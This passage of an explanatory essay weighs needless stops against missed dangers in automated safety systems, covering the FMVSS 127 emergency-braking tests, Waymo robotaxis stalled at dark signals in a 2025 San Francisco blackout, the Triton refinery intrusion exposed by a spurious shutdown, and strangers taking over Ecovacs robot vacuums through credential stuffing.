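Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in the United States in 2024, is meant to limit both errors in the same machine, with tests for false activation as well as for braking in time. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* describes the main braking requirements, which cover new cars and light trucks. A steel plate of the kind that road workers lay over a trench is one of the objects for which a car should not brake, and it is defined in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

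| Situation | Speed | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle ahead in the lane | Up to 62 mph | Avoid hitting it |
| Imminent crash with a vehicle | Up to 90 mph | Brake automatically |
| Pedestrian ahead, by day or in darkness | Up to 45 mph | Brake automatically |
| Steel plate on the road | 50 mph | Add less than 0.25 g of braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 50 mph | Add less than 0.25 g of braking |

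The steel plate reflects radar strongly but is harmless to drive over, and the parked cars are close to the car's path but not in it. A limit of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, still lets the car brake mildly by mistake. It is about a third of the hardest braking that Uber's software allowed.

These tests catch only gross errors. A car that crosses the plate five times without braking could still brake on up to 45% of such plates, at 95% confidence. The tests also leave out the overpass shadows and curved guardrails that truckers complain about. A maker could pass every test without knowing how many hours its cars drive between false alarms.

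The requirement to avoid other vehicles at 62 mph makes false alarms harder to prevent, because a faster car has to start braking farther from the obstacle, when its sensors have gathered less evidence. By the same formula as before, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about two seconds of warning at 62 mph, twice as much as at 31 mph. The system in the 2017 Volvo could prevent a collision with another vehicle only when the difference in speed was 31 mph or less.

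Carmakers say the rule is too demanding. Their trade group sued in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the group's head, John Bozzella, as saying that without major changes the standard would make cars behave unpredictably and confuse drivers. His members would have to pay for the improvements, but the v/2a formula supports part of his argument, because earlier braking makes mistakes more likely unless the sensors improve.

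NHTSA has estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion or more, which is roughly $360 per vehicle if spread over about 16 million new vehicles. As an invented example, if one needless braking in 10,000 caused a $100,000 crash, each needless braking would cost $10 on average. The rule would then still be worthwhile if it caused fewer than about 36 extra needless brakings over a vehicle's life. Its value therefore depends on how many it causes, which the false-activation tests don't measure.

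NHTSA seems to want that number too. On 24 November 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, it asked the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Despite the headline, the extension is only a proposal. If NHTSA adopts it, the deadline would move from September 2029 to September 2031 for major carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers.

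NHTSA's main reason for the delay is that cars still miss dangers. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety advocates consider the delay unnecessary. Nearly all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, because 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to install it. The delay would therefore affect how well these systems have to work rather than whether most buyers get one.

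### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

A robotaxi has no driver to override a needless stop, so it may sit in the road until a remote worker helps it or someone comes to retrieve it. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that stalled driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews.

The problem occurred on a larger scale in the city on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams, although nobody had attacked the cars. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

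Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

Asking a human for help can therefore fail when many machines become uncertain at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request. If 20 cars ask at once, all get an answer within 30 seconds. If 200 ask at once, the last waits five minutes. An operator that plans for the average number of requests will have too few workers during a blackout, and an attacker who wanted to block streets could try to cause the same surge. Waymo's cars might have done better with a degraded mode that let them cross slowly without permission, although a wrong decision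 at a dark junction could injure someone.

### The shutdown that exposed an attack

A needless stop can also reveal an attacker, as happened at a refinery in Saudi Arabia. In 2017 intruders broke into its network and installed malicious software, later named Triton, on its safety controllers, which serve the same purpose as a factory robot's safety circuit. In 2022 American prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute with taking part. They said the software was designed to let the refinery run unsafely while everything appeared normal.

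The intruders accidentally triggered a shutdown that exposed them. The security firm FireEye investigated and found that the controllers' redundant processors had compared their programs, detected a mismatch, and shut the process down. A safety engineer would call this a spurious trip, because nothing was wrong with the process itself. The refinery had shut down in the same way about two months earlier, but engineers had reportedly blamed an ordinary fault, and they found the intruders only after the second shutdown.

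Triton is a strong counterexample to the premise that attackers lose little when an attempt fails. The intruders had spent months inside the network, and one error exposed their software to defenders worldwide. They could have practised on their own controller at little risk, but a failed attempt at the refinery was visible.

It also suggests that operators should investigate stops they can't explain. Worn parts or software bugs will cause most of them, as the base rate implies. But operators who restart a refinery or a robot fleet after every unexplained stop without investigating lose some of their best evidence of an intrusion. The refinery's first shutdown gave its staff a chance to find the attack two months sooner.

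The refinery's safety controllers were separate from its control system, but the intruders could still reach them over a network. A physical key that could have blocked changes had reportedly been left in the wrong position. A robot's safety circuit is similarly exposed if someone can change its settings remotely. Unlike the refinery, which could shut down safely at some expense, a walking humanoid may not be able to shut down safely at all.

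### Strangers in the vacuum cleaner

The best-known malicious takeovers of household robots happened in May 2024, when strangers took control of several Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in American homes. In October, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an attacker had shouted racist abuse at a Minnesota family through their robot's speaker. In Los Angeles, an attacker used a robot to chase a family's dog. These attackers meant to distress their victims, unlike the engineer who accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums or the researchers who tested Shark's.

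Ecovacs said that the attackers had used credential stuffing, which is trying e-mail addresses and passwords stolen from other websites in case people have reused them. This is a simple probabilistic search. If one stolen password in 1,000 works, an attacker who tries 100,000 gets into about 100 accounts without knowing anything about robots. He doesn't care whose accounts they are, so the 99,900 failures hardly matter unless the company notices and blocks him.

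A PIN was supposed to protect the camera even from someone who had the password, but security researchers had already shown that it could be bypassed because the app checked it and the robot and the company's servers did not. Makers can defend against stolen passwords with ordinary measures such as limiting login attempts and asking for a second proof of identity. These measures will sometimes lock out a legitimate owner, but that false alarm only delays cleaning by a day.

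The attackers drove the robots and used their speakers. Most laboratory attacks have not gone that far against an unwilling victim. The attackers could do little physical harm because the machines were small, slow and low to the ground. With the same kind of access to Yarbo's mowers, they would have controlled spinning blades.

### Injuries from attacks

The deaths and injuries in Tempe and San Francisco came from ordinary faults, while the attacks on the refinery and the vacuum cleaners frightened people or cost them money without injuring anyone. This gives some support to the premise that missed dangers do more harm than false alarms, since one missed pedestrian was killed and one misjudged crash cost Cruise millions of dollars. But investigators choose their cases by the harm done, and nobody has added up the small losses from needless stops, so their total could be large.

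Accidents also can't show how often attacks will happen, because that depends on what attackers decide to do. The woman in Tempe crossed where Uber's software did not account for pedestrians, but she wasn't trying to defeat it.

An attack that injures someone might also be recorded as an accident. Investigators in Tempe could reconstruct events to a fraction of a second from the car's detailed sensor data and video from inside and outside it. A cheap household robot may keep no such log, and hospital staff treating a crushed finger have no reason to ask who sent the robot's command. The refinery's engineers had far more data than such a robot might provide, yet they reportedly mistook an attack for a fault the first time.

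Even a reliable record of harmless attacks would give limited reassurance if the number of attacks were small. By the rule of three, 30 attacks without an injury are consistent with an injury in up to about one attack in ten. The record would also be of little use for judging stronger machines, because 30 harmless takeovers of vacuum cleaners don't show what would happen if a stranger took control of an exoskeleton's motors.
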